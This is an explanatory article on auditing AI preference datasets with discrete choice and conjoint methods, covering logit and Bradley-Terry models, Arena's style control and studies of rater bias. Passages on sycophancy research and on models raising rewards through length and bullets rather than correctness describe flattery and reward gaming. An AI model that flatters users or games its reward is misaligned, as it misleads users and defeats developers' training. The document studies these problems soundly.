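# Auditing human preference datasets with conjoint and discrete choice methods

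## What a preference dataset records and how a choice model reads it

A preference dataset contains prompts, candidate AI responses and human judgments of which response is better. AI developers use these datasets to train language models to give answers that people like. The raters may be paid annotators or users voting on the answers they receive.

Auditing a preference dataset means estimating what its raters reward. A developer may hope that they reward correct and honest answers, but suspect that they also reward long, friendly or neatly formatted ones. Economists, marketing researchers and political scientists faced the same problem earlier when they studied how people choose between train journeys, consumer products and election candidates. In each case, people choose between whole options, and the researcher wants to know how much they valued each feature.

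Two of their tools can also be used to study AI responses. The first is the choice experiment, in which people choose between options whose attributes the researcher has varied by design. An attribute is any property on which responses differ, such as length, and a level is one of its values, such as 200 words. The second is the random utility model, a statistical model that estimates a weight for each attribute from people's choices.

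### From a rater's choice to a trained model

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps in making a preference dataset. Someone, often the rater, supplies a prompt. Language models then generate candidate responses, and the rater marks which one is better. Developers ask for comparisons largely because they are easy to make. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as politeness or tone have no single correct version for a model to copy.

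The developer then trains a reward model on the labels. A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, and training pushes the reward of the chosen response above that of the rejected one. The developer often builds the reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing its last layer with one that has a single output. The reward model then takes the place of the raters as the developer trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards. This training includes a penalty for moving too far from the language model's starting point. Without the penalty, the language model could drift toward responses that score well only because of errors in the reward model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

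Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. It keeps the same formula for the rater's choice but expresses the reward through the language model's own probabilities (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). With either method, the language model can pick up rater habits that have nothing to do with quality.

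### One label, many possible reasons

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on responses from 21 language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered with a full sentence naming Cyril Ramaphosa, a caveat that its information ran only to its last update, and a suggestion to check a current source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

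The rater may have preferred the winning answer because it correctly named Ramaphosa, but it was also longer (about thirty words against two), more courteous, and open about its uncertainty. The two responses differ in at least four ways, and the dataset records only which one the rater chose. A rater who cared only about length would have made the same choice, as would one who disliked the hedging but accepted it to get the right name.

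In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) call differences bundled together like this "aliased". Their example is an earlier study of attitudes to immigration, in which researchers changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together in a news story. That design could show whether the combined change mattered, but it could not separate the effect of the name from the effect of the country.

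Collecting more labels does not by itself remove aliasing. If the correct response is also the longer one in every pair, ten million labels can't separate the effects of correctness and length any better than one label can. The auditor needs pairs that differ in different combinations of features, including some in which the longer response is the wrong one. Movva and colleagues use the term "measurable preferences" for the features that vary within pairs, and "expressed preferences" for the features that predict which response wins. If every pair in a dataset compares two neutral responses, the auditor can't learn from it whether raters like warmth.

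A reward model may accurately predict which response a rater will choose, but it does not show why. It computes the prediction from an internal representation of thousands of numbers (4,096 for LLaMA 7B, 12,288 for GPT-3), none of which is labeled with an attribute such as "correctness".

### From utility to a choice probability

A random utility model starts from the assumption that each response has some utility to the rater, an overall attractiveness that nobody observes directly. Part of it is systematic and depends on the response's known properties; call this part V. The rest is noise, ε, and covers everything the researcher has left out: a moment's inattention, a word the rater happens to dislike, an attribute that nobody thought to record. For two responses A and B,

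U(A) = V(A) + ε(A)

U(B) = V(B) + ε(B)

and the rater picks the response with the higher total. Because of the noise, the researcher cannot say which response will win, only how likely each is to win. Write d for the difference in systematic utility, V(A) − V(B). Then A wins whenever ε(B) is smaller than ε(A) + d.

Calculating a number from this requires an assumption about how the noise is distributed. Modelers usually assume that each response's noise is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, which resembles the normal bell curve but is slightly lopsided. This distribution is convenient because the probability that a draw falls below x has a simple formula, exp(−exp(−x)).

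Suppose that A's noise happens to equal x. The probability that A wins is then exp(−exp(−(x + d))). Now average this over every value x might take, weighting each by the Gumbel density, exp(−x) · exp(−exp(−x)). With the substitution t = exp(−x), the average becomes the integral of exp(−t(1 + exp(−d))) over t from zero to infinity, and that integral has a simple value:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

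This is the logistic function, which equals one half when d is zero and approaches one as A's advantage grows. In *Derivation of the logit model*, Bierlaire starts from the same assumptions but allows any number of options, which gives the logit model.

Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(V(A)) turns it into exp(V(A)) / (exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B))). This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Developers use it to train reward models, with the reward in place of V. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) sets up reward learning this way, with Gumbel noise on each annotator's utilities. An auditor who fits a logit model to preference labels therefore makes the same assumption about how raters behave as any developer who trained a reward model with the standard formula.

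The formula contains only the difference d, so adding the same amount to both utilities changes nothing, and any property that A and B share cancels out. An audit therefore cannot recover from the choices how good a response is in absolute terms.

The choices also don't determine the overall scale of the utilities. The derivation fixed the variance of the noise at π²/6, or about 1.6, and utilities are measured relative to the spread of that noise. Louviere, Flynn and Carson (2010), in *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis*, stress that estimated weights are inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. If two groups of raters have the same priorities but one is more careless, that group's estimated weights will be smaller. Small weights may therefore mean that raters care little about the attributes or that they were not paying attention.

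### Splitting utility into attributes

So far V is a single number per response. To find out what raters reward, the auditor writes it as a weighted sum:

V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Each x is the response's level on one attribute, and each β is an attribute weight, the change in systematic utility when that attribute moves from one level to another. Conjoint analysts call this weight a part-worth.

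Liu and colleagues write a simple reward model in the same form and show that fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the differences in features between the chosen and rejected responses. The audit fits the same equation to the same kind of label, but it uses a handful of named attributes that a person picked instead of the reward model's thousands of unnamed numbers.

Limiting an audit to features with plain-language descriptions reduces its predictive accuracy. Across seven datasets, Movva and colleagues found that such features achieved about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. They had first removed questions with objectively correct answers, so the figure applies to matters of taste and is little guide to how well raters spot errors.

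The weighted sum also assumes that the value of one feature doesn't depend on the others. Bullets, for example, would be worth the same in a long answer as in a short one, which may well be false. Louviere and colleagues criticize the common practice of running experiments too small to test this assumption.

### An invented audit

The following example and all its numbers are invented. A developer wants to know how its raters weigh five attributes of a response. The last column gives the win rate of a response with the attribute over an otherwise identical response without it.

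| Attribute | Levels | Weight (invented) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | one factual error; no factual error | 0.80 for no error | 69% |
| Length | 100, 200 or 400 words | 0.40 for each doubling | 60% for one doubling |
| Tone | neutral; warm and agreeing | 0.35 for warm and agreeing | 59% |
| Formatting | plain; bulleted | 0.25 for bulleted | 56% |
| Honesty | does not admit uncertainty; admits uncertainty | −0.20 for admitting it | 45% |

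A profile is a combination of one level from each attribute. These attributes allow 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 profiles.

The invented raters look fairly sensible when each row is read separately. They put twice as much weight on avoiding an error as on a doubling of length, and their least sensible preference is a mild dislike of admitted uncertainty. Problems appear when the attributes conflict.

Let response A be correct, plain and 100 words long. Response B is bulleted, runs to 400 words and contains one factual error. The two are alike in tone and honesty, so those attributes drop out. A gains 0.80 for having no error. B gains 0.80 for two doublings of length and 0.25 for its bullets. The difference in systematic utility is

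d = 0.80 − 0.80 − 0.25 = −0.25

and A's probability of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(0.25)), or about 44%.

So raters who care more about correctness than any other attribute in the table still choose the wrong answer more often than the right one. The ratio of two weights gives how much of one attribute offsets the other, and here two doublings of length offset one error. The extra length therefore cancels the error, and the bullets give the wrong answer its advantage.

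A reward model that learned these invented weights perfectly would give B the higher reward. Correctness would still raise the reward, and the highest-scoring of the 48 profiles is a correct response that is also long, warm and bulleted, with no stated uncertainty. But a language model that cannot get the facts right could still raise its reward by writing longer responses and using bullets.

The 44% would appear only across many such comparisons. It describes the raters as a group, and raters who want quite different things could together produce the same figure.

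### Where the methods come from

The idea of noisy utility dates to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that when people compare two things, each makes an impression that varies in strength from one occasion to the next, and people choose the one that makes the stronger impression. Thurstone assumed that this variation follows a normal distribution. In 1959, R. Duncan Luce derived a closely related model from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what other options are available.

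The economist Daniel McFadden drew on both. With normal noise, the choice probabilities have no closed-form formula when there are more than two options. McFadden assumed Gumbel noise, which gives one, and this made the theory practical for real markets.

McFadden's test case was BART, the rail system then under construction around San Francisco. In Access Magazine, McFadden recalls that the official forecast had BART carrying about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team surveyed travelers before the system opened, modeled their individual choices and forecast 6.3%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden adds that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses once BART was running. This matters for audits of raters, which aim to measure the individual weights, because a model can predict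 the total accurately even when some of those weights are wrong.

Conjoint analysis has a different origin. In 1964 Luce and John Tukey published a mathematical theory of how a ranking of combinations can break down into separate contributions from the parts. Green and Rao introduced the approach to marketing in 1971, and *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) credits Green and Srinivasan with advancing and popularizing it there. In early studies, people rated complete profiles. Researchers later shifted toward asking people to choose between profiles, a format called choice-based conjoint.

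Brauner treats choice-based conjoint and discrete choice experiments as the same method. Louviere and colleagues strongly object to this. They argue that the theory behind traditional conjoint analysis describes the behavior of numbers rather than people and does not account for error, whereas a discrete choice experiment starts with the error term and derives everything else from it. They add that a choice experiment always offers at least one feasible option, while a conjoint study may ask people to rank a Ferrari, a Hummer and a Rolls Royce even if they can't afford any of them.

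They concede that many studies with "conjoint" in the title are really discrete choice experiments. Raters' labels are noisy choices, so analyzing preference data requires a theory of the noise, which matters more than the method's name. "Choice experiment" is an adequate umbrella term for any study that has such a theory.

In 2014 Hainmueller and colleagues showed that if researchers assign the attribute levels in a conjoint study at random, they can estimate each attribute's effect on people's choices without modeling how people decide. Their measure, the average marginal component effect (AMCE), is the change in the probability that an option is chosen when one attribute changes level, averaged over the other attributes. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes it as one of the quantities that conjoint studies most often estimate.

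### Existing labels or a new experiment

An auditor can fit a choice model to labels a developer has already collected or run a new experiment to produce better ones. Auditors can use these two approaches to answer somewhat different questions.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) audits existing ratings in PRISM. Among responses to the same prompt, controlling for the model that wrote them and their position on the screen, an answer one standard deviation longer was rated 5.56 points higher. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.93 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers with ratings 2.14 points lower. These associations may not be causal. For example, longer answers often contain more information, which raters may have been rewarding instead of length.

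Movva and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own regressions, saying they cannot be sure that the features they find cause raters' choices. But they add that a model can learn a feature whether or not it is causal, which is a good argument for auditing existing labels. If long answers win in the training data for any reason, a reward model may learn to favor length, and a developer needs only the association to foresee this.

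A developer who wants to know what the raters themselves value, such as whether they would still pick the longer answer if it contained nothing extra, needs pairs of responses that differ only in length, and somebody has to write them. In the invented audit, the informative comparison was between a short correct answer and a long wrong one. An existing dataset may contain very few such pairs, particularly if its stronger models write answers that are both longer and more accurate. In an experiment, the researcher can create as many as the budget allows.

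## Estimating attribute weights from labels already collected

The cheapest audit uses labels that a developer already has, so it needs no new raters or responses. The auditor measures each attribute in both responses of every pair, subtracts one measurement from the other, and fits a logistic regression that predicts the rater's choice from the differences.

### Measuring, subtracting and fitting

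Some attributes can be measured just by counting. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. They used simple text patterns to count the headings, list items, bold phrases, code blocks and emoji in each answer. They counted only what the voter had seen before voting, because in 11.2% of the conversations the user kept chatting afterward, and that later text can't have influenced the vote.

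Tone, correctness and honesty have no such text pattern, so auditors usually ask a language model which response shows more of the attribute. They code the answer as +1 for response A, −1 for response B and 0 for neither.

In the invented audit, the comparison between the short correct answer (A) and the long, bulleted wrong one (B) becomes one row of data: +1 for correctness, −2 for length (two doublings), −1 for formatting, and 0 for tone and honesty. The regression then looks for the weights that make the raters' actual choices most probable across all the rows. It uses the same logistic function of d, but d now includes some controls:

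d = α + θ(A) − θ(B) + β₁Δ₁ + … + βₖΔₖ

Each Δ is the difference between A and B on one attribute. The controls include α, the advantage of appearing in A's position on the screen, and θ(A) and θ(B), the overall strengths of the models that wrote the two responses.

The auditor has to choose a scale for the differences, and the choice affects the estimated weights. Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference in counts. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) divides the difference by the sum of the two counts, on the grounds that a 20-word gap is a much bigger contrast between responses of 20 and 40 words than between responses of 500 and 520. This works well for length but less well for formatting, because one bold phrase against none gets the same value as thirty against none. Weights estimated on different scales are not comparable, even when both studies call the attribute "length".

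Published results also come in different units. Zilinskas and colleagues report changes in the odds of winning. Their figure of +11.0% for bold text corresponds to an attribute weight of about 0.10 per standard deviation, so a response with one standard deviation more bold text than an otherwise equal response would win 52.6% of the time.

### Controlling for position, model and length

Raters may favor whichever response appears on the left. Compar:IA's voters did not, since the first model won 49.94% of the time. Arena, a similar website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in 2026 it found that voters in these comparisons favored the left-hand response, and that models from the same organization as the one used earlier in the chat also had an advantage. Arena added a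 term to its regression for each bias. Position matters most to an audit when it is correlated with an attribute, for instance if a dataset always shows the wordier model first. Shuffling the order after voting doesn't remove the bias, so the auditor should keep a record of the original order.

The model that wrote the answer matters more. Strong models may write longer and more heavily formatted answers but win for other reasons. When Zilinskas and colleagues left out terms for the model, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning. Including those terms reduced the figure to 11.0%. The estimate for sentence length fell from 23.7% to 2.3%, so nearly all of the apparent preference for long sentences came from differences between the models.

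A model term, though, captures only how good a model is on average. The same model may write fuller and better organized answers on subjects where it is also more accurate, and the regression will still attribute some of the effect of accuracy to organization.

Whether to control for length is a harder choice because length is both an attribute of interest and a sign of other attributes. Movva and colleagues control for the difference in word count in all their regressions because they want to know what raters reward apart from length. But a longer answer may also be more complete, in which case controlling for length removes some of the credit for completeness. It makes sense to fit the regression with and without length and report both results. If the weight on bullets shrinks sharply when length is added, the data provide little evidence about the effect of bullets alone.

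### Style control on the Arena leaderboard

This regression is best known for ranking models. Arena's leaderboard comes from a Bradley-Terry fit, in which each model's score is its θ. In August 2024 LMSYS, which then ran the site, added four differences between the two responses to the fit: length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. A model's score then reflects how often it wins after the regression accounts for these features.

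Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th.

The style weights are the most interesting part for an audit, though most users of a leaderboard would ignore them. Length had a weight of 0.249 per standard deviation, which corresponds to a win rate of about 56%. Lists had a weight of 0.031, headings 0.024 and bold 0.019. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, because longer answers contain more lists and the regression attributed some of the effect of length to them.

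These numbers should not be treated as fixed measures of human taste. In the Compar:IA data, bold text had a slightly larger weight than length. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Arena's method to rate ten models trained by AI agents, with votes from conference visitors and people online. Its results from two rounds, held within weeks of each other, appear below next to Arena's.

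| Attribute | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, round 1 (795 votes) | RSI Arena, round 2 (1,096 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The weight on bold text disappeared between rounds. The cause could be a change in the models, whose answers the agents had revised, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be noise. A thousand votes are too few to separate the effects of four attributes that tend to appear together.

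Style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, as Huang and colleagues note. In August 2025, Arena returned its search leaderboard's default to the plain Bradley-Terry model after noticing that style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. Other leaderboards add different controls. *MedArena* (2026), which ranks models by clinicians' votes, adds whether a response contains citations, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) adds loading time, which isn't in the text of the response.

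Adjusting a ranking for style may also remove some real quality. To test this, Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of what models can do, for the 38 models that appeared in both. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the index. Controlling for formatting gave 0.703, a difference well within the margin of error, and controlling for length and language as well gave 0.635. The comparison therefore shows no sign that the adjustment brings a ranking closer to capability.

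### Using a language model to label the attributes

Arena's four features say nothing about correctness, honesty or agreement with the user. From 2023 researchers began to have language models label these.

*DecipherPref* (Hu et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to help break down pairs of summaries that OpenAI's raters had compared, then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the resulting factors. The qualities raters liked most varied with the task and genre, but they more consistently disliked summaries that were too short, went off topic or contained made-up facts.

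Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked whether raters reward sycophantic responses, which seek approval by telling users what they want to hear. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose between an assistant's responses. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used Bayesian logistic regression to predict the crowdworkers' choices from GPT-4's labels. The prior put most weights close to zero, so a feature needed consistent support in the data to get a large weight.

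The regression, which used 23 labels with plain names, correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset was only slightly more accurate, at about 72%.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. But no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, which is the size of the effect of bullets in the invented audit. The raters also rewarded truthfulness. Sharma and colleagues conclude that preference data "somewhat" encourages responses that match the user's views, which is as strong a conclusion as their results support.

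In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li and colleagues (2024) did a similar analysis of about 5,200 Chatbot Arena conversations, using GPT-4-Turbo to score each response on 29 properties. People were fairly insensitive to errors, favored responses that supported their own stance, and disliked it when a model admitted its limits. All three findings would worry a developer who hopes that raters reward correctness and honesty.

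The results on agreement look different once the labels separate users who are right from users who are wrong, since agreeing with someone who is right is just being correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge whether each claim a user made was valid and to score how far each response went along with it. They report the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. This gap was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset that Meta built to capture diverse values. They call the preference for validation weak.

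That reading needs some care, because in many pairs both responses agreed with the user to the same degree, and such pairs can't reveal a preference either way. Dropping them changes the comparison:

| Dataset | Pairs with equal agreement | Gap | Win rate of the more agreeable response, where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 39.6% | +10.6 points | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | +8.6 points | 59% |
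| Community Alignment | 69.8% | +1.5 points | 52% |

HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena now look the same, and a warm, agreeing tone has a 59% win rate in the invented audit. That effect is modest for any one pair but not negligible for a model trained on many pairs. These are raw shares, without controls for length or model.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as with valid factual claims (14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena). An exception was Chatbot Arena users' invalid claims about moral or personal matters, where the gap was 23.4 points. For the same kind of claims in Community Alignment, the gap was −2.3, so those raters slightly preferred the less agreeable response. A single weight for "agrees with the user" averages over these differences, so an auditor who cares about sycophancy should at least let the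 weight differ between valid and invalid claims.

### Finding attributes that nobody listed

All these studies started from a list of attributes that somebody had thought of. Movva and colleagues wanted to find the ones nobody had.

They first convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. The result represents how the two responses differ, but people can't interpret the numbers directly. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct this difference from a small set of features, using only a few for each pair. Here the set has 32 features, and each pair uses four on average.

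Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and writes a short description of the feature, such as "uses emojis". Another model then uses the description to label 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these labels correlate significantly with its actual values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features in a dataset passed. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each remaining feature relates to the raters' choices, controlling for length.

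They score the predictions by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher probability of A winning to a pair that A won than to a pair that A lost. Guessing scores 0.5. On the five datasets with separate results, the readable features averaged 0.672 and a reward model averaged 0.766. The features almost matched the reward model on LMArena (0.700 against 0.716) but fell far short on HH-RLHF (0.587 against 0.789).

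On HH-RLHF, Sharma and colleagues' 23 labels did about as well as a reward model. Movva and colleagues used a different subset and measure, so the contrast between the two studies is only suggestive. One plausible reason is that GPT-4 had the prompt as input when it labeled whether a response was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, whereas the sparse autoencoder had only the responses. When Movva and colleagues let the embeddings of prompts and responses interact, prediction on HH-RLHF improved from 0.647 to 0.674.

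Some of the effects are large. On LMArena, Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold) raised the predicted win rate by 19 points, and refusing the user's request lowered it by 31. Each figure is the difference in predicted win rate between responses that have more of the feature than their rival and responses that have less. The invented audit instead measures effects from 50%, and on that scale a formatted response would win about 60% of the time and a refusal about 35%.

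Raters in different datasets often wanted opposite things. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, the feature PRISM's raters disliked most. A developer who pools several datasets averages over these conflicts. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered preference by 14 points in HH-RLHF, and cautious, noncommittal framing lowered it by 21 on LMArena. These features combine honest doubt with evasion, so the results can't show that raters penalize honesty itself.

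These results reveal little about how much raters value correctness, because the study left out questions with objectively correct answers. Movva and colleagues excluded them because correctness might have dominated the raters' decisions and because embeddings are unlikely to encode it. For example, a right and a wrong answer to the same sum can have almost identical embeddings. The large effects of formatting and refusals are therefore not evidence that raters care more about style than about truth.

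### Where the weights can mislead

The most serious problem is unmeasured quality that correlates with a measured attribute. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes a response both longer and better.

For example, suppose an auditor studying the invented raters measures length but not correctness. The responses in every pair match in tone, formatting and honesty, but one is twice as long as the other. In 40% of the pairs only the longer response is free of errors, in 10% only the shorter one is, and in the other 50% the two are equally correct. With the true weights of 0.40 for a doubling of length and 0.80 for having no errors, the longer response wins 77% of the time when it alone is correct, 40% when only the shorter one is, and 60% when they are equally correct. Overall it wins 64.7% of the time, and the regression gives a length weight of 0.61, about 50% above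 the true value. More data would make the auditor more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

An attribute that never differs within a pair gets no usable estimate, because its column in the data is all zeros and every weight fits equally well. Movva and colleagues show that which preferences can be measured depends heavily on how a dataset's creators generated the responses. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to have conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from many models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses with deliberately diverse values, and these differ mostly in content. An auditor would therefore learn little about refusals from Community Alignment, however many raters took part. Auditors can check which attributes differ within pairs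 before anyone pays for labels, because the check requires only the responses.

Even a measurable attribute may vary only in unusual contexts. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability did badly, with an effect of −34 points, although three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political center or on the left. The raters were probably objecting to irrelevant advice rather than to environmentalism, because many of the prompts had nothing to do with the environment. For example, someone who asked for help building a website got advice on hosting companies that use renewable energy. The estimate is right for those prompts but would be badly wrong for a question about solar panels.

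Errors in machine-made labels also distort the estimates, usually by shrinking the weights. Suppose exactly one response in each pair contains an error, the two are otherwise alike, and a language model identifies the correct one 80% of the time. The invented raters choose the truly correct response in 69% of pairs, but they choose the one labeled correct in only 61%. The estimated weight on correctness therefore falls from 0.80 to 0.46. An auditor would conclude that little more than one doubling of length makes up for an error, when it actually takes two.

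This casts some doubt on Li and colleagues' finding that people are insensitive to errors. The finding may be true, but a labeler that often misjudged what was an error would produce the same result. Systematic mistakes are worse. If the labeler tends to mark long answers as correct, then when both responses in a pair have the same label, the longer one is less likely to be truly correct, and the regression will understate how much raters like length for its own sake.

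The remedy is to have people label a sample and compare their labels with the grader's. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this, and their grader matched the human majority on 92% of 299 examples. Most descriptions from Movva and colleagues' method match their features less closely. The average correlation between a feature and the labels made from its description was only 0.33, so the descriptions are better used as leads to follow up than as definitions.

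### Why a correlation can still matter

A reward model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the raters' choices. Movva and colleagues tested the effect of one feature, refusal, in data from LMArena, where voters overwhelmingly chose unsafe answers over refusals. They took up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, switched the labels so that the refusal won, and trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Its other abilities did not measurably change.

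This experiment shows that a feature identified by regression can be used to find the labels responsible for a reward model's behavior. Because it tested the reward model and not the raters, it doesn't show why the voters disliked refusals, though the developer didn't need to know that.

However, a reward model takes the whole response as input, including attributes the auditor didn't measure. If long answers win because they are more complete, a good reward model might learn to recognize completeness, while a poor one might rely on length. The regression can show that this shortcut exists, but it can't predict which models will learn it.

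The developer also can't tell from a correlation alone what to do about it. Switching labels was a reasonable fix for refusals because the developer already knew which answer should win. For length, the right fix depends on why raters prefer longer answers. If they are rewarding padding, penalizing length in the reward model would help, but if they are rewarding completeness, the penalty would teach the language model to leave things out. Zilinskas and colleagues face the same ambiguity with bold text and lists, and conclude that resolving it would require an experiment that varies the presentation but not the content.

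## Writing test responses that differ in known attributes

An experiment that varies presentation but not content needs responses whose differences the researcher knows exactly. The researcher has to choose the attributes, define their levels, write the responses and check that nothing else changed. Mistakes at this stage can't be repaired later, because no choice model can separate the effect of an attribute from the effect of something that always changes with it.

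### Choosing the attributes

The obvious attributes to vary are those that predicted choices in existing labels and those the developer most wants raters to reward. Researchers who study chatbots often ask people which attributes matter instead. *Patient-Centered Communication Preferences in AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots* (Angermayr, Neuendorf and Scherr, 2026) began with 24 features of a consultation, such as empathy and cost. Its 414 participants repeatedly saw four of these features and picked the most and least important. The top six went into a choice experiment, with two levels each.

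Ranking attributes by how important people say they are is a sensible way to find out what users ask for, but a poor way to choose attributes for an audit. People picked "length of response" as least important 445 times and as most important only 127 times, so it was not among the final six attributes. Yet length had the largest of the four style weights on Arena. Raters may reward length without thinking it matters, and a ranking would remove such attributes even though an audit should detect them.

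Language models can also suggest attributes, a function included in Brauner's open-source platform for conjoint studies. Brauner warns that the suggestions may merge attributes that tend to occur together. For example, "professionalism" could combine tone, formatting and confidence, which would make its weight hard to act on.

The researcher must also decide what stays fixed. In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) separate the content of a text from its style. Their example is an instructor who can make a course description more direct but can't turn a course on Bayesian statistics into one on organic chemistry. In an audit, the prompt and the claims in the response stay fixed, apart from any planted error.

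### Levels for the five attributes

In one invented prompt, a user says they are taking their children to Stonehenge because old places are better than theme parks, and asks where the stones came from and what the monument was for. Test responses to this prompt can vary correctness, honesty and tone in a separate sentence each.

| Attribute | Levels (invented) | Rule for writing them |
|---|---|---|
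| Correctness | "Most of the smaller stones came from Wales." / "Most of the smaller stones came from Ireland." | One false claim that a rater can look up, in the same place in both versions |
| Honesty | "It was probably built to honor the dead, though nobody knows for certain." / "As for its purpose, it was built in order to honor the dead." | The doubt concerns an open question, and both versions give the same answer |
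| Tone | "What a lovely plan, and I completely agree that old places beat theme parks." / "Here is an answer to your two questions about the stones and their purpose." | The response agrees only with a matter of taste |
| Length | 100, 200 or 400 words | The same claims at every length |
| Formatting | One paragraph / one bullet per sentence | The same sentences in the same order |

An error added to a test response should be plausible and matter to the question. An obscure error mostly tests raters' expertise, and an absurd one may look like a joke. Errors should be about equally serious across prompts, since the experiment will average over them.

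The doubt must not concern the planted error, because a response that says the stones "may have come from Ireland" is less misleading than one that says they did, so changing honesty would also change correctness. Even with the wording in the table, the two attributes overlap a little. The confident sentence states more than archaeologists know, and a strict reader might count it as a second error. Giving the same answer in both versions limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

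Tone can also conflict with correctness. If the user had said that the stones came from Ireland, no correct response could agree. Agreeing about theme parks avoids this conflict. A developer who worries about agreement with false beliefs should test it as a separate attribute.

Admitting uncertainty usually takes extra words. Suppose it adds 25 words to a 100-word response and the researcher doesn't compensate. With the invented weight of 0.40 for each doubling of length, the extra words add 0.40 × log₂(125/100), or about 0.13, to the response's score. The experiment would then estimate the weight for admitting uncertainty as −0.07 instead of the true −0.20, and the developer would conclude that raters hardly mind it. In a 400-word response, the same 25 words add only about 0.03, so raters would wrongly appear to dislike admissions of uncertainty more in long answers. To avoid these errors,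 the honesty sentences in the table have 13 words each and the tone sentences have 14 each. The padding in the second version of each is deliberately dull, because useful padding would add information.

Length is the hardest attribute to define because a 400-word response can make either the same claims as a 100-word one or more. The first kind lets the developer test whether raters reward length alone, but 400 words on three facts may be tedious in a way that real long answers are not. If the study has room for another attribute, the researcher could vary the number of relevant facts separately.

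Changing one attribute of a response can change how raters perceive another, even if the text holds the second attribute constant. In the PRISM data that *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* analyzes, length was the text feature most strongly associated with how factual people thought a response was. If a longer response seems more accurate even though it makes the same claims, that perception is one way length influences the choice. The researcher should measure this effect and not try to remove it by editing the responses.

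### Describing a response or showing it

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by describing the options in a table. Wang, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Women’s Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women’s Health*, asked 957 women at a hospital in Hebei Province, China, to choose between two hypothetical chatbots or neither. They described each chatbot by its levels on six attributes and did not show the women any chatbot answers. They had selected the attributes through a literature review, three rounds of consultation with ten experts and a trial survey of 100 women.

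The largest weight was 1.085, for "very practical" information over "very impractical". An accuracy of 100% had a weight of 0.940 over an accuracy of 60%, and "very easy to understand" had 0.907 over "harder to understand". The levels in between are also informative:

| Stated accuracy | Weight, compared with 60% |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.561 |
| 80% | 0.511 |
| 90% | 0.637 |
| 100% | 0.940 |

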